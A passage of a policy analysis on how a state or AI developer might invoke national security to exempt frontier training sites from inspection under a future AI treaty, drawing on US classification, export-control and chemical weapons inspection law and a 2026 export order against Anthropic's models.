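The state would have a better argument for a wider claim if the armed forces came to depend on the data center. An inspector who learned where its power and cooling systems were vulnerable could help an enemy attack it. This concern is realistic. *Army plans to host new commercial data centers* (Nieberg, 2026) cites a report that Iranian drones struck three Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026. According to Escobar, the Army had not finished assessing how to protect the Fort Bliss site as of May. But this concern would justify hiding only the security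 plans and parts of the power system, and inspectors could still count chips in the commercial halls.

On-site power could also make these data centers harder to monitor from outside. The Army's developers are supposed to build their own power supplies, and El Paso Electric did not know whether the Fort Bliss site would connect to its grid. If the site never connects, the utility will have no consumption records for outside analysts to compare with declared activity.

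## How could commercial training come to be called security-sensitive?

No public evidence shows that classified work takes place in the clusters where frontier developers train their commercial models. A state that wanted to keep inspectors out of those clusters would therefore need some reason to treat the commercial training itself as a security matter. US law provides several possible ways to do this, and the government has already used one, export controls, against a frontier developer.

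### Classification by executive order

Presidents set the rules for classifying information by executive order, and the standard rules are in Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. The President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials with written authority decide what to classify. They may classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone else produces for it.

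A company's own training run generally fails that test, because the developer pays for the run and owns the code and weights. This remains true if an agency buys access to the finished model. The order defines control as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it, and no agency originated the model. A training run under a defense contract could pass the test. So could material that officials bring to the developer, such as the results of secret evaluations of its models. The developer would have to protect that material wherever it was kept.

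The order also bars officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. A treaty the United States has ratified is part of its law, so classifying a training run to hide a breach of an AI agreement would probably break this rule. But a challenger would have to show that the official meant to hide the breach, and the official could almost always point to some real military use of the model.

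### Work that is secret from its creation

The Atomic Energy Act goes much further. It makes information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never dealt with the government. Lawyers call such information "born secret." It stays secret until federal officials, today mainly in the Energy Department, decide to release it.

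The courts have never fully settled whether the government may suppress private work this way. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on the question.

The act covers only nuclear information. If a model could explain in detail how to build a nuclear weapon, officials might argue that its weights contained such information, but Congress would have to pass a new law to make frontier training secret in general. Some policymakers have suggested classifying AI research. The nuclear law is the obvious template, although researchers could invoke the First Amendment to challenge any ban on publishing. Such a law would be the broadest of these routes because it could cover a commercial training run even if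 the developer had no defense contract.

### Secrecy orders on patents

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the patent office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. These orders can apply to private companies with no government funding. An order normally lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it. The inventor can appeal or seek compensation.

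A developer that applied to patent a new training method could receive such an order. The developer would then have a legal reason to hide that method from a foreign inspector, perhaps by withholding part of its code, but the order would not cover the building or the chips. Developers can avoid these orders by keeping their methods as trade secrets instead of patenting them. A company that wanted a security label could file a patent application in the hope of getting one, but a defense agency would have to agree.

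### Showing technology to a foreign inspector

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that under the US "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Most inspectors under an AI agreement would be foreign nationals, so a developer might need a Commerce Department license before showing them controlled technology or code.

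Whether an inspector's visit involved a release would depend on what the inspector did. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, so walking through a hall and counting chips probably wouldn't be one. Reading a training program's source code is much closer to the usual meaning of a release. According to the Harvard Law Review, access to a model's weights is probably a release too, but sending questions to a model and reading its answers probably would not be.

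The technology must also be on a control list or otherwise need a license. The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have created a category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Commerce can instead send an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that one company now needs a license to export a particular item. This is the quickest route because it requires no new law, defense contract or public announcement.

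Export law is also the easiest barrier for a government to remove if it is willing to admit inspectors. The Commerce Department could license the visits or write an exception into its rules, which already contain one for inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Export law would therefore stop an inspection mainly if the government wanted it to.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

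In June 2026 Commerce sent such a letter about two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5, the more powerful one, was available only to the US government and a few dozen companies because Anthropic considered it too dangerous for the public. Fable 5 was essentially the same model with added safeguards, and Anthropic had just released it widely.

On June 12, three days after Fable's launch, Commerce ordered Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the order followed reports that users could get around Fable's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks, and it gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had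 no way to limit Fable to Americans, so it took both models offline for everyone.

Anthropic said the government had not specified its security concerns. In AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law. On June 26 Commerce restored access to Mythos for a limited group of vetted users, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. HSF Kramer calls this the first time export controls were used to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

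The legal basis was weak. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted foreigners of every nationality. It also did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. A legal technology company with staff in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that using a model over the internet is not a release of the model's technology.

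Commerce restricted the use of finished models. It did not restrict Anthropic's training runs or close its buildings, so the episode is not a precedent for refusing an inspection. But a similar letter could cover training code or weights, and it would apply to foreign inspectors just as Commerce's letter applied to foreign employees. If an AI agreement gave a state several days to prepare for inspectors, the state would have plenty of time to send such a letter.

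### Government access before release

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an order creating a security label for commercial models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattack and defense. The director of the National Security Agency, the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models." Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners.

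Developers can ask for a decision during a model's development, so a commercial model could receive the label before its training ends. A state could then cite the label as official evidence that the training run was sensitive, and foreign inspectors would have trouble disputing that because the process behind the label is secret. However, the label does not make the model classified or give anyone a right to close a facility.

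The order makes participation voluntary and says that nothing in the relevant section authorizes mandatory licensing. Just Security, a legal commentary site, argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory system with no basis in statute. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration has created a mandatory system in practice. Its main evidence, besides the action against Anthropic, is that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request and waited until July for approval of a broad launch. The think tank is a frequent critic of the administration, but OpenAI itself announced that the government had asked for the limited release.

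The administration finished the framework around the beginning of August and chose not to publish it. Only participating companies would receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In October, Adam Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. (Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two are not independent.) The last question matters most for inspection, because if the framework does restrict sharing, a developer might already have promised Washington not to show a covered model to the kind of people who would inspect it.

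Conner's questions remain open. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for the framework, the names of the participants and the legal authority behind it, as its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains. On October 30 the government told the group that it would release none of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the government's list. The framework is a seven-page document, and national security is among the reasons for withholding it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite a September agreement with the group. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

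If the United States treats even its rules for testing commercial models as a national secret, it could plausibly do the same with records of how developers train those models. Inspectors would need some of those records to account for a site's chip-hours.

### Who would want the label?

A developer might want a security designation to protect its trade secrets, because security is a more persuasive reason than commercial harm for refusing inspectors. The designation could also keep inspections from interrupting a training run, or make the company harder to sue if the relevant evidence became secret.

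Secrecy can also help large developers against smaller ones. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House framework favors the big companies because they have read the rules and most open-source developers have not. A large developer whose sites were exempt from inspection would have a similar advantage over a rival whose sites were open to inspection.

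The state may have its own reasons to call commercial training security-sensitive, such as preserving a military lead or escaping limits it accepted only reluctantly. HSF Kramer describes the US government in 2026 as seeking unrestricted use of AI for itself while curtailing foreign access to the most advanced models. A government with those aims would be reluctant to let foreign officials examine its leading developers' work, even if it had signed a treaty requiring it to.

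A claim of security sensitivity is hardest to expose when it suits both the company and the state. When they disagree, at least one has a reason to speak publicly. The public learned about the June directive because Anthropic announced it, and lawyers could examine its legal basis because Bloomberg published the letter. A developer that welcomed a designation would have no reason to announce it or challenge it in court. It could give officials technical arguments for secrecy, the officials could supply the legal authority, and few outsiders would know enough to contradict them.

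Commercial and state secrecy already overlap in the framework records. The government withheld 28 messages that identify trusted partners, citing both national security and commercial confidentiality. It said the names came from confidential customer lists that it had received for national security purposes. A claim to exempt a training site from inspection could combine both grounds in the same way, and inspectors would struggle to tell how much of the secrecy protected the country rather than the company's business.

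The interests of company and state can also diverge, as they did in June. Frontier developers sell their models around the world and employ many foreign researchers, so a label that keeps out foreign inspectors could drive away customers and staff. They would have to pay for security clearances and secure buildings too. The government might refuse a developer's request for an exemption if turning inspectors away would damage relations with other parties to the treaty.

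Even so, a developer that dislikes a designation may not fight it. Anthropic negotiated with Commerce and left the lawsuit to one of its customers. HSF Kramer suggests other companies might get faster and better results the same way. That is sensible commercial advice, but it means a lack of public protest would be poor evidence that a designation was justified.

### The case for a sincere designation

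Officials could treat frontier models as sensitive in good faith. Mythos reportedly found flaws in widely used software that human researchers had missed for decades, and HSF Kramer cites a report that Mythos also found vulnerabilities in classified government systems. The use of Claude in the Iran campaign showed that frontier models have military value too. A foreign government would want to know how such models work and where they fail.

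The weights are especially valuable because anyone who stole them along with the model's architecture would have the complete working model without paying to train it. Even without the weights, a rival can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

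These risks are a much stronger reason to protect the weights than to keep inspectors out of the building, since inspectors can count chips without access to the weights. Training logs are a harder case because they could reveal how much computing a developer used and how it organized the work. A sincere official might reasonably refuse to hand over complete logs. But the state could instead offer a summary that inspectors could check in some other way, and its willingness to do so would be some evidence of good faith.

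### Signs of a strategic designation

No government is known to have designated an AI facility as security-sensitive to escape a treaty, and there is no AI agreement to escape. Inspectors could nevertheless look for several signs:

| What inspectors could examine | More consistent with a sincere designation | More consistent with a strategic designation |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | It came before any proposal to inspect the site | It came soon after a treaty signing or an inspection request |
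| Breadth | It covers the rooms, data or models that hold a secret | It covers the whole campus, including ordinary commercial halls |
| Other foreigners | The operator keeps out foreign staff and customers too | Foreign staff and customers still enter areas closed to inspectors |
| Domestic regulators | Officials with security clearances can still inspect | Those officials also lose access |
| Other evidence | The state offers power readings or checkable records | The state offers nothing in place of access |
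| Duration | It ends when the sensitive work ends | It continues after the work has moved elsewhere |

Foreign governments can easily misread the timing of defense contracts, even though it is easy to observe. If treaty talks had been under way in May 2026, those governments might have thought the Pentagon was preparing to block inspections when it was actually looking for more AI suppliers.

The treatment of domestic regulators is more revealing, but mainly when they lose access. A state that needs to keep secrets from foreigners has little reason to exclude its own cleared officials, so their exclusion would suggest that the state or the developer had something else to hide. Continued access would prove much less, because those officials work for the government that made the claim and might keep quiet about what they found. The government can also keep its own access while outsiders lose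 theirs. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) says that a Commerce-affiliated testing body was reportedly told to stop publishing its findings about leading models.

The June episode shows how mixed these signs can be in a real case, though it did not involve a treaty. Commerce's order was far broader than the military intelligence rule behind it. A critic in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were more interested in hurting a company they had been feuding with than worried about the model. On the other hand, the order treated Anthropic's foreign employees like any other foreigners, as a sincere fear of leaks would require, and Commerce lifted it after 18 days. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns, according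 to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Outsiders could not determine the motive even though they could read the letter, and inspectors who wanted to challenge a designation might not be able to see the letter behind it.

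## Does the cost of classified status deter false claims?

Inspectors may never see the evidence behind a security designation, but the burdens that come with classified work might deter false claims. A company that does such work must guard its buildings, keep most foreigners away from the work and wait months for the government to approve its staff and equipment. A frontier developer might decide that it would rather let inspectors count its chips. If so, false claims would be rare, and nobody would have to prove bad faith.

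Full classified handling would badly damage a commercial AI business. The argument that this deters false claims fails if a developer can get an exemption from inspection without most of that handling, or if the government pays for it.

### What a cleared site must do

US companies that handle classified information must follow 32 CFR Part 117, a set of industrial security rules published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. To do classified work on its own premises, a company goes through roughly these steps:

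1. A government agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, sponsors the company. A company can't apply for its own facility clearance, according to the eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, and it must need the access for a legitimate government purpose.
2. The company discloses its foreign ties. If officials think a foreign owner, lender or customer could influence it, the company must reduce that influence, perhaps by handing a foreign owner's voting rights to cleared US citizens.
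3. The company appoints US citizens to manage security and watch for insider threats. These officials and the site's senior manager need clearances themselves.
4. Employees who will see classified information get personal clearances and sign nondisclosure agreements. Each must also need the information for the job.
5. The company installs approved safes, vaults or secure rooms, often with monitored alarms. The government separately authorizes any computer system that will process secrets.
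6. Government reviewers return regularly, sometimes unannounced, and may examine any area the company controls. The company also inspects itself at least once a year.

Many companies never take the fifth step, because their employees see secrets only at government sites or other companies' premises. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) counted more than 12,000 cleared facilities, of which only 3,658 were approved to store classified material. About seven in ten therefore had no permission to keep secrets on site, so a facility clearance alone would be a very weak reason to turn inspectors away.

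A developer can't classify its own work, and an ordinary commercial training run doesn't meet the government's test for classification. If a company wants something it developed outside a classified contract to be classified, it must ask an agency, and the information must incorporate secrets the company had already received. A developer would therefore need an agency's cooperation to make a false claim under these rules.

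### Money and waiting

The best official cost figures are from fiscal 2017, when the Department of Defense put the total for companies approved to store classified material at no more than $1.486 billion. The largest facilities spent an average of about $4.8 million, and small businesses about $134,000. The government's oversight office then suspended the survey until it had a better method.

The government spent far more on its own secrets. The National Archives' *Information Security Oversight Office Releases FY 2017 Report to the President* (2018) estimated the annual cost at over $18.39 billion. That estimate is uncertain. In FCW's *Why it's time for a major tech overhaul of the classification system* (2018), the head of the oversight office admitted he didn't know whether the CIA's figures included the guards at its gate.

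More recent figures are available for construction costs. Intelligence work requires a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, a room or building that resists eavesdropping. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) puts large SCIFs at around $500 per square foot and says small or complex ones often cost more than $1,000. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives a range of $350 to $1,000. Rooms for ordinary secret material can be simpler.

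These prices would not deter a frontier developer. Suppose a training hall covers 200,000 square feet and holds 100,000 chips that cost $20,000 each. At $500 per square foot, secure construction would cost $100 million, or 5 percent of the $2 billion spent on chips. A 2,000-square-foot secure room at $1,000 per square foot would cost $2 million.

Waiting for government approval could cost a developer much more. An industry representative complained in March 2026 that facility accreditation was taking 12 to 18 months, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). At the same meeting, a government official reported that authorizing classified computer systems took 64 days on average.

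Individual clearances also take months. ClearanceJobs, a site for workers with security clearances, reports that industry applicants in fiscal 2026 waited an average of 197 days for a secret clearance and 243 for top secret. A government progress report, *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)*, gives 92 and 205 days, but it covers applicants across government and leaves out the slowest tenth of cases.

At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle would cost $4.8 million a day, as much as one of the largest cleared facilities spent on security in 2017. If the chips stood idle through a year's delay in approval, the loss would be about $1.75 billion. A developer could avoid most of this loss by seeking approval while the data hall was under construction, or by training commercial models there until approval came through.

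### What a developer would lose commercially

Staffing would be an immediate problem, because companies must make every effort to keep non-citizens out of jobs that may require classified access. Officials can make an exception for a non-citizen with rare skills that a contract urgently needs, but only if no suitable US citizen is readily available. Even then, the person can't see top secret or intelligence information.

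The damage would depend on how many of a developer's researchers are foreign citizens. Surveys of AI talent are a poor guide because they usually record where researchers were born or educated. A researcher born abroad who has become a US citizen can get a clearance, while a permanent resident who has lived in the United States for decades generally can't.

US citizens would face restrictions too. They would wait months for clearances, and the company could not get clearances for spare employees in advance. Once cleared, they would generally need government approval for private trips abroad. Some researchers would probably prefer to work for a competitor.

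Classified status would also hurt a company's foreign business. To limit foreign influence, officials can ask the company to reduce its foreign income or end agreements with foreign lenders. The paperwork is also slow for a company with customers around the world. At the March meeting, another industry representative said that answering a single question about agreements with foreigners could require months of internal coordination.

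Classified status might make a model impossible to sell. When a contractor puts classified information into a new form, the new material takes on the markings of the original, so a model trained on secret documents would probably have to stay secret. If a developer claimed an exemption for a training run and then sold the resulting model to the public, inspectors would have good reason to ask what had been secret about the run. The developer might have an answer, such as a classified method that no customer could infer from the model.

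Researchers could not publish classified results or discuss them even after a leak, because leaked information remains classified. Development would also slow, because every new engineer and computer system would need approval first.

### When a false claim does not pay

A simple inequality shows what deterrence requires. A false claim does not pay for the developer when:

(1 − s)C + qP > B

B is the benefit of avoiding inspection, and C is the full cost of classified status, including lost business. The state pays a share s of that cost, so the developer bears (1 − s)C. If q is the chance that the claim is exposed and P is the penalty for exposure, the expected penalty is qP.

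As an illustration, suppose that avoiding inspection is worth $500 million to a developer and that classified status for its whole training site costs $600 million. Suppose also that the developer has a 10 percent chance of exposure, which would cost it $1 billion.

| | Developer pays everything (s = 0) | State pays 90 percent (s = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's cost, (1 − s)C | $600 million | $60 million |
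| Expected penalty, qP | $100 million | $100 million |
| Total expected cost | $700 million | $160 million |
| Benefit, B | $500 million | $500 million |
| Result of a false claim | Loses $200 million | Gains $340 million |

With these numbers, deterrence fails once the state pays more than a third of the cost. If the state paid 90 percent, the expected penalty would have to exceed $440 million to deter a false claim. That would require a penalty above $4.4 billion at the same 10 percent chance of exposure, or a chance of exposure above 44 percent at the same $1 billion penalty.

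Neither q nor P would be high under the industrial security rules alone. Government reviewers check whether a company protects its secrets, not whether the work needed to be secret, and they work for the government that would claim the exemption. P is currently zero because no AI agreement exists to penalize a false claim.

The inequality also covers only the developer's side of the decision. Only the state can invoke the exemption, and in the second column it pays $540 million. A government might think this worth paying if it expected to lose a military lead through inspections. If the government and the developer planned the claim together, the subsidy would only move money between them. To deter them both, the full cost plus the expected penalties would have to exceed their combined benefit.

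### Where the argument fails

The state already pays to process facility clearances and vet contractors' employees. Contractors may also be able to charge security costs to their contracts if the agency agrees. Lost foreign sales are harder to reimburse, but a generous enough contract could make up for them.

Recent reforms reduce the burden further. In September 2026, the Department of War (2026) announced plans for about 50 mobile SCIFs to help more companies do classified work. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, says it is unclear whether companies will have to pay to use them. A separate pilot program lets small contractors and universities use a provider's classified systems instead of building their own. Since January 2026, companies that follow government procedures have also been able to approve their own open storage areas, secure rooms where classified material can stay outside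 a safe.

These reforms are meant to bring more companies into defense work, and a mobile SCIF is far too small to hold a frontier training cluster. But if an AI agreement let one secure room exempt a whole campus from inspection, a government could park a mobile SCIF beside a commercial data center and claim that the entire site was exempt.

In that case, classified status would be cheap even without a subsidy. Suppose a small enclave costs $20 million and the expected penalty is still $100 million. The developer would spend $120 million, on average, to gain a benefit worth $500 million. This is a more serious weakness than subsidies because the developer could easily afford the enclave without help. Under the industrial security rules, companies are also supposed to clear no more employees than they need, which encourages them to keep classified work small. That is sensible security practice,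 but it lets a company acquire genuine classified status while most of its business carries on as before.

A government might use one of the looser labels available for commercial models, such as an export restriction, instead of requiring classified handling. An export restriction might keep foreign employees away from a model, but the developer would not need cleared managers, vaults or classified networks. The developer could keep selling the model at home and would bear only part of C.

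Even where the full rules apply, officials can waive them. A company must explain why a requirement is impractical, propose other safeguards and say how long the waiver should last. The government that wants the exemption would decide whether to grant it.

Developers that already do classified work have another advantage. They have already paid for security managers and dealt with their foreign ties, so a false claim would cost them only what the new site adds. If a developer loses its defense business, as Anthropic did in 2026, officials may end its clearance once it no longer needs access to secrets, and this advantage could disappear. Still, a false claim would cost the least for the developers most likely to have a plausible military reason for an exemption.

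### Requiring the full burden

An AI agreement could close several of these gaps by requiring full classified handling for everything an exemption covers. To shield 100,000 chips, a state would have to keep them all in approved rooms and on classified networks, with only cleared staff operating them. Models produced on those chips would stay secret unless officials formally released them. A $20 million enclave would shield only the chips inside it. The developer would gain almost nothing from a false claim because inspectors could still enter the commercial halls.

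This rule would burden an honest state very little, since the state would protect a real secret in the same way without a treaty. States have good reason to protect such secrets. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that in 2023 a Pentagon security agency reviewed thousands of incidents that likely involved foreign attempts to steal classified information and technology from industry (GAO 2026).

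The rule would also make last-minute claims harder, because a developer can't quickly turn a commercial training hall into an approved one with a cleared workforce, even if a government signs the contract in a day. The agreement would have to disregard waivers and temporary approvals, because US officials can grant a company interim clearance at their discretion and let employees start work before their vetting is complete.

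Subsidies would remain a problem, because a government can quietly reimburse a developer for vaults and guards. The limits on staffing and commercial use therefore matter most. A government would have more trouble hiding foreign engineers at the site, or a commercial model that the developer trained on supposedly secret chips.

The strongest objection to the rule is that it could push more AI work into secrecy. A state that wanted an exemption badly enough might accept the full burden of classified status and classify training that would otherwise have been commercial. Foreign researchers would have to leave, and the remaining staff would publish less. Employees who noticed a treaty violation or a dangerous model could face criminal penalties for disclosing classified details. Other governments might then know less than they would have under a false claim, when foreign staff and customers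 could still see some of the developer's work.

Most developers would resist this because they need to sell their models. The danger is greater if the state is willing to pay for a model that the developer can't sell, because the full burden of classified status would then deter neither of them. Capping the total number of chips a state could exempt would reduce the incentive, because classifying another training hall would not keep inspectors out once the state reached the cap.

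## When can the US President refuse a chemical weapons inspection?

An AI agreement could cap the number of exempt chips and still fail if a party's own law let its government turn inspectors away for other reasons. The United States already has such a law for chemical weapons, a 1998 statute that lets the President refuse an inspection anywhere in the country after deciding that it may threaten national security. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States joined in 1997, gives the President no such right.

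### What the treaty requires

Each party to the Chemical Weapons Convention must accept challenge inspections at any site it controls, and in return it can request them of any other party. Managed access, which lets the inspected state limit what inspectors see, makes this tolerable for states with military secrets. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies calls the right to request these inspections a key element of the treaty's verification system.

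The Chemical Weapons Convention also protects the inspected state from spying and harassment. The requesting state must hand over the information behind its suspicion, and the Executive Council can stop an abusive request by a three-quarters vote. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and none may be a national of either state, so if China requested an inspection of an American site, the team would include no Chinese inspectors. China could propose an observer, but the United States could refuse, and the final report would record the refusal.

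The deadlines run mostly from the inspectors' arrival in the country:

| Time | What must happen |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The OPCW tells the state which site it will inspect |
| Within 12 hours of arrival | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| Within 24 hours | The state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| Within 36 hours | The state brings the inspectors to the perimeter |
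| Within 108 hours | The state lets the inspectors inside |
| Up to 84 hours after that | The inspection ends, unless the state agrees to extend it |

The 108 hours include 36 for the state to bring the inspectors to the site and up to 72 more for the two sides to negotiate the perimeter. If they fail to agree, the state's proposed perimeter becomes the official one. But it must enclose the whole area in the original request, and the state must still provide access within that area. The state can therefore delay the inspection by proposing a different perimeter, but it can't exclude any building that way.

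While the two sides negotiate, inspectors can photograph departing vehicles and look inside many of them, but they may not search people or private cars. These exit checks work reasonably well for chemical weapons, which are bulky and leave traces. They would also stop a truck full of chips from leaving a data center unnoticed, but an employee could carry out a model's weights on a few storage drives, or the operator could send them over a network. An AI agreement would need to require the operator to preserve its records from the moment the state receives notice.

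If the state hides something inside the perimeter, the treaty suggests ways to show that it is harmless, such as lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from its entrance. The final report, which goes to every party, must assess how much access and cooperation the inspectors received, so there is a record if a state hides most of a site and offers little in return.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state the right to protect its national security during an inspection only "under managed access," so the right covers what inspectors see at a site, not whether they get in. This passage and most of the deadlines are in an annex. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* confirms that the annexes bind the parties as fully as the articles do.

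### The one-sentence exception

The United States needed a domestic law to carry out the treaty, partly so that inspectors could enter private property when the owner objected. In October 1998, Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, which makes it illegal to willfully block an authorized inspection.

The act's national security exception, 22 U.S.C. 6727, allows the President to deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The denial must be consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons.

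The exception covers private factories as well as military bases, and the facility does not need to hold classified information or do defense work. It applies to any "request to inspect," so the President can refuse routine inspections as well as challenge inspections. If Congress put the same sentence in a law implementing an AI agreement, a developer's defense contract would help the President justify a refusal, but the President could refuse without one.

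The President can refuse an inspection by finding that it could cause harm, even if the harm is unlikely or minor. This threshold is very low, because almost any visit by foreign officials to a sensitive site carries some risk. The President also does not have to consider whether managed access would remove the risk. Even if covering one machine would protect the only secret in a building, the statute would still let the President keep inspectors out of the whole building.

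The sentence does not require the President to give reasons, notify Congress or offer inspectors other evidence, and it sets no end date for a refusal. The same act has stricter rules for waiving sanctions. The President must impose sanctions on a foreign government that knowingly helps an inspector leak American trade secrets. To waive them on national security grounds, the President must send both houses of Congress a written certification with reasons, according to the U.S. Code. The act also requires an annual report to Congress, but the report covers inspections "made" during the year, so a refused inspection might never appear in it.

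The section's opening words about eliminating chemical weapons are the only real limit on the President's power to refuse an inspection. A President who turned inspectors away to hide a weapons program would violate them. But the section names nobody to review the decision, and it is hard to see who would challenge it in court. A company that wanted to keep inspectors out would have no reason to sue, and a foreign government would struggle to persuade an American court to overrule the President on national security.

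### Other ways to limit an inspection

The act contains several narrower restrictions. No inspection can take place without authorization from the US National Authority, a role President Clinton gave to the State Department in 1999. An FBI agent must accompany most inspection teams.

Under the U.S. Code, private owners may also withhold consent "for any reason or no reason," in which case the government needs a warrant. For a routine inspection, a judge must issue the warrant promptly if the government shows that the treaty covers the site and that the inspectors selected it properly. A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause, the same standard that police must meet to search a home.

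The warrant standard is demanding for an inspection meant to clear up a suspicion, because the requesting state may have good reason to worry without enough evidence to convince an American judge. The problem could be worse for AI, since satellite images and electricity records can show that a data center is large but not that it is training a forbidden model. Inspectors might need to enter the building to get the evidence required for a warrant. A tip from an employee could provide that evidence, but an agreement can't depend on one.

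The warrant rule is much easier to reconcile with the treaty than the President's power to refuse. The treaty requires states to allow the greatest access they can, taking into account their constitutional duties on property rights and searches. Its drafters thus expected some countries to require warrants. If a judge refused one, the United States would still have to make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion by other means.

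The President can also object to individual inspectors, a right the treaty gives to states. Under the act, the President must give great weight to a reasonable belief that the inspector has links to terrorism, has committed what US law would treat as a felony, or would pose a risk to national security or the country's "economic well-being." Under the U.S. Code, no court may review the objection. The economic ground could cause problems under an AI agreement. People who know enough to inspect a frontier training cluster will often have worked for a developer or a chip company, and the government could describe many of them as a commercial risk.

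The act, as codified in the U.S. Code, also bars anyone from sending samples collected in the United States to a laboratory abroad. The OPCW can analyze samples on site with a portable laboratory or send them to a network of approved laboratories. Samples from an American inspection could go only to a laboratory in the United States, so other parties would have to trust an analysis done entirely within the country under suspicion.

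The nearest equivalent for AI would be a ban on taking copies of chip logs or training code out of the country. Inspectors could accept such a ban if they could bring their own trusted equipment and study the records on site. Without that equipment, they would have to rely on computers that the inspected state controlled. The chemical weapons act also denies inspectors access to research data unless the treaty requires it. A similar clause in an AI law could cause disputes over nearly every training record, since much of a frontier developer's training is research.

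By law, the government may not require a company to give up a constitutional right related to the treaty to win a federal contract. The Pentagon therefore can't require a contractor to agree in advance to warrantless chemical weapons inspections. If Congress applied the same rule to AI, defense contracts could help a developer keep inspectors out, but the government could not use those contracts to make the developer admit them without a warrant.

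The act also lets a company sue the US government if an inspector reveals the company's trade secrets, and the government gives up its usual immunity from such suits. Once the company makes a plausible case, the government has to disprove it. A similar rule for frontier developers would weaken the argument that they can protect their commercial secrets only by refusing inspections, although compensation could not make a stolen model secret again.

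### Why Congress added the restrictions

Many senators distrusted the treaty in 1997. The Heritage Foundation warned in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that inspections would impose heavy costs on American chemical companies. It also argued that inspectors might visit farm businesses, because some fertilizers and pesticides contain chemicals that weapons makers can use.

Some senators would support the treaty only with conditions. Senator Rod Grams of Minnesota backed the treaty with all 33 conditions then before the Senate, according to the Congressional Record of the ratification debate. The Senate dropped five and approved the treaty in April 1997 with the other 28. Two of those required the President to certify that samples would stay in the country and that officials would obtain warrants when owners refused consent. The 1998 act turned both promises into law.

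Congress was also worried about constitutional rights and leaks. The Senate's version of the implementing bill, the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997*, already had sections on constitutional rights and on the government's liability for damage.

The reasons for the President's power to refuse are less clear, because the act does not explain it. The best evidence is a critical article in Issues in Science and Technology, *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, written while Congress was still considering exemptions. It says some members feared that inspections would expose US military and business secrets. The article calls those fears false and points out that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all accepted the treaty's inspection rules.

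The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had the most secrets to lose, and they thought managed access would protect their secrets. That is a strong point against the exception, though not a conclusive one, since these agencies worked for a President who wanted the treaty. A defender of the exception could also argue that no set of rules can foresee every secret, and that a President needs a last resort if covers and locked rooms are not enough. But an exception meant as a last resort could have set a higher threshold and required the President to explain why managed access had failed.

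The article predicted that other countries would "surely exploit these loopholes" and that the exemptions would backfire when those countries refused American requests. It is unclear whether any other state has copied the American provisions. But even a country without such provisions could refuse an inspection and point out that the United States reserves the right to do the same. This would make American complaints less persuasive, though it would not be a legal defense.

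### A refusal that breaks the treaty

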